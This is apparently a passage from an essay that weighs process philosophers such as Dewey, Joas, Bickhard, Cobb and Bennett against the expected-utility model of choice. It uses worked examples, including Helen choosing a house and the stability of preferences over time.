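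This may matter to a government that wants to move Maria's village and compensate everyone who lives there, though it makes no difference to a shopkeeper who wants to predict what she will buy. Before the move, she might accept no less than $100,000 for losing her neighbours. Ten years later, after city life has changed her, she might think $20,000 would have been enough. Each sum correctly reflects a ranking, and the model doesn't determine which ranking the government should use to set the compensation. Rosa had the same problem when she had to choose weights for her past, present and future selves.

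### Finding out what one wants

The philosopher John Dewey questioned whether people have their goals before they start looking for ways to achieve them. He used "end-in-view" for an idea of a result that guides what someone is doing now. In his account, people revise these ideas as they learn what the results would involve. In his example of archery, people set up targets to make their shooting better and more interesting, rather than shooting because there are targets.

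Dewey also used a comic story by Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like the taste, so they keep building houses and burning them down to get more. Dewey argued that there would be nothing absurd about this if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means.

Decision theorists can agree with him about the pork, because they would evaluate the outcome "roast pork and no house". A longer case shows where they disagree. Suppose Helen wants to build a house.

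1. She starts with the goal of having a wall of glass that faces the hills.
2. While pricing the glass, she learns that the hills are to the north, so the room would be cold and dark in winter.
3. She visits other houses to see how people deal with this. In one of them she sits in a small kitchen in the morning sun, and finds that she cares more about this than about the view.
4. Her goal is now a house with a sunny kitchen. She reconsiders a cheap plot that she had rejected because it had no view.

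The second step fits the standard model, because Helen has only learned what her plan would cost. The third step is harder to fit. A defender of the model can say that she always ranked morning sun above a view, or that she always wanted comfort and has learned what makes her comfortable. Dewey would answer that "comfort" was too vague to guide her until her search made it more specific. Buchanan made a similar claim about traders.

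Helen's final choice fits both accounts, but the accounts can make different predictions. If she was discovering a hidden ranking, the order in which she saw the houses shouldn't affect her plan once she had seen them all and remembered them equally well. If her goal was forming as she searched, the order might matter, because seeing a house with a view might have set her thinking about views and changed how she then judged the sunny kitchen. An experimenter could test this on many people by varying the order of the visits.

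### What rational action presupposes

The sociologist Hans Joas builds on Dewey and other pragmatists. In a conversation with Otto Scharmer, *Action Is the Way in Which Human Beings Exist in the World*, he describes rational action as the dominant model in economics. In *The Creativity of Action*, Joas argues that all human action is creative. He finds that theories of rational action presuppose an actor who

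- can act in pursuit of definite goals
- controls her own body
- is independent of other people and her surroundings.

Joas thinks people sometimes meet these conditions, and he wants to explain how they come to do so. For the first, he argues that people usually begin with habits and vague hopes, and form a definite goal when something gets in the way. For the second, he points out that people often have to give up control of their bodies. Someone who tries hard to fall asleep will probably stay awake, and someone trying to look serious can burst out laughing. For the third, he relies on George Herbert Mead's view that children come to see themselves as separate people through the way others respond to them.

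The book's abstract calls this a third model of action, which includes both rational action and action that follows norms. Joas therefore allows for the kind of choice decision theorists describe.

A preference ordering also requires less than Joas's list suggests. If Helen can't fall asleep at will, a modeller can replace "fall asleep" with "lie down in the dark" in her options. Even if she learned from her parents to value a sunny kitchen, the ranking can still be hers today. Joas's criticism therefore applies mainly to people who treat the three conditions as features that every actor has from the start.

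### Options as anticipations

The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard uses process metaphysics to explain how an agent can have options at all. *Inter- and En- activism* (Bickhard, 2016) begins with two ways in which something can be stable. An atom holds together until something hits it hard enough, and it would remain stable if isolated from everything else. A candle flame goes out if isolated, because it needs a continuing supply of wax and oxygen.

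Only the flame has to be maintained, so only the flame can have something that contributes to its persistence. Bickhard bases norms on this difference. The flame's heat, for instance, is functional for the flame because it helps keep it burning. A bacterium can also switch between swimming on and tumbling as its situation changes.

More complex agents have to select what to do next, so they need some indication of what they can do in their situation. In Bickhard's example, an agent that anticipates being able to get a beer from the fridge is wrong if it is in the middle of a forest with no fridge. He considers such anticipations the basic form of representation, because they can be true or false. Many enactivists reject representations inside the organism, but Bickhard thinks their arguments count only against other theories of representation.

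If he is right, an option is a prediction the agent makes about what it can do, and the prediction may be false. This is compatible with Hausman's account, in which the agent's beliefs help determine its feasible options, and suggests where those beliefs might come from. It explains less about how the agent ranks its options, because what helps an agent persist may not be what it prefers, as with the enactivist concept of value.

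### Can a process have a preference ordering?

Bickhard argues that processes are basic throughout nature, partly because what we call particles are, in physics, excitations in fields. Even if he is right, this doesn't settle whether an agent's preferences are complete or transitive. A process can rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and an unchanging soul could have gaps in its ranking. To show that the model is wrong, a process philosopher has to identify something it gets wrong, not just something it leaves out. A map of an underground railway leaves out the streets, but passengers can still use it to change trains, and it misleads only someone who uses it to decide whether to walk.

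Daly and Cobb mostly accept this. In his entry for the Whitehead Research Project, Cobb grants that much economic behaviour fits Homo economicus and that theories based on it are useful for prediction. A critic therefore has to make the charge of misplaced concreteness separately for each use of the model. Cobb's best example is the economist Lester Thurow's claim that agriculture had been the great area of progress in American society since the Second World War, because output per hour of work had grown most there. Output per hour is a reasonable way to compare productivity but a poor way to decide whether life in farming towns had improved, since much of the gain came from replacing family farms with large businesses, and many small towns declined as a result.

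A utility function over histories lets the value of a moment depend on its past, which answers the complaint that the model can represent only momentary states. It doesn't fully answer Dewey, because the modeller has to list and rank the complete histories, while Helen's search changes which histories she can think of and how she compares them.

Process biologists themselves offer another reply. Dupré and Nicholson say we can treat an enzyme as a thing when we study the reaction it speeds up, because it stays stable for much longer than the reaction takes. By the same reasoning, we can treat a preference as fixed if it lasts much longer than the decision and the consequences we are interested in.

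If a preference has a 10 per cent chance of changing in any year, the chance that it lasts a week is 0.9^(1/52), or about 99.8 per cent, so someone choosing next week's holiday can safely treat it as fixed. The chance that it lasts twenty years is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, which makes it a poor basis for a pension plan. Helen's goal changed during the search, so even a few weeks may be too long to treat her preferences as fixed.

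The money pump argument survives in the same way. It requires the traveller who pays the last dollar to be the one who held the first ticket. Dupré and Nicholson explain how the Great Red Spot, a storm on Jupiter, has lasted for centuries by saying that each stage helps to cause the next. The traveller's stages are connected like this too, so they can make up one traveller who ends up three dollars poorer.

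Against these replies, the process philosophers' case is strongest on two points. First, a stable preference needs an explanation, and a utility function doesn't provide one. If singing with friends every week sustains someone's love of choral music, she may lose it after moving to a town with no choir, and we can't learn this from her present ranking alone. Second, if a relationship forms the person who does the ranking, a term for it in her utility function doesn't express that. These points limit what the model can explain, but neither shows that it fails to describe her choices while her preferences are stable.

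### Is there a rival theory?

Process philosophers have not produced a general theory of choice to replace expected utility, and many don't want to. Bennett would keep the existing mathematical models and reconsider them as circumstances change, an approach she calls nesting static thinking in process thinking. She quotes Daly and Cobb's remark that economics need not "junk" its axioms. This is advice about when to trust a model, and it can't be used to predict what Helen will build.

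Bennett makes one testable claim, that the theory of Homo economicus makes people more selfish. She cites studies in which people trained in economics acted more like the theory's self-interested individual, and viewed greed more positively, than other people did. But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the same students before and after their courses and compare them with similar students in other subjects.

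She also uses the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities sometimes manage shared resources better than private owners or the state. The finding fits the idea that people act as members of communities, but Ostrom based it on studies of institutions, and one can accept it without accepting Whitehead's metaphysics.

The models in which preferences are most like processes come from psychology. One of them, decision field theory, makes testable predictions, but its original version keeps the payoffs fixed. To build a rival model, a process philosopher would have to let the payoffs change as well, and say in advance what would change them.
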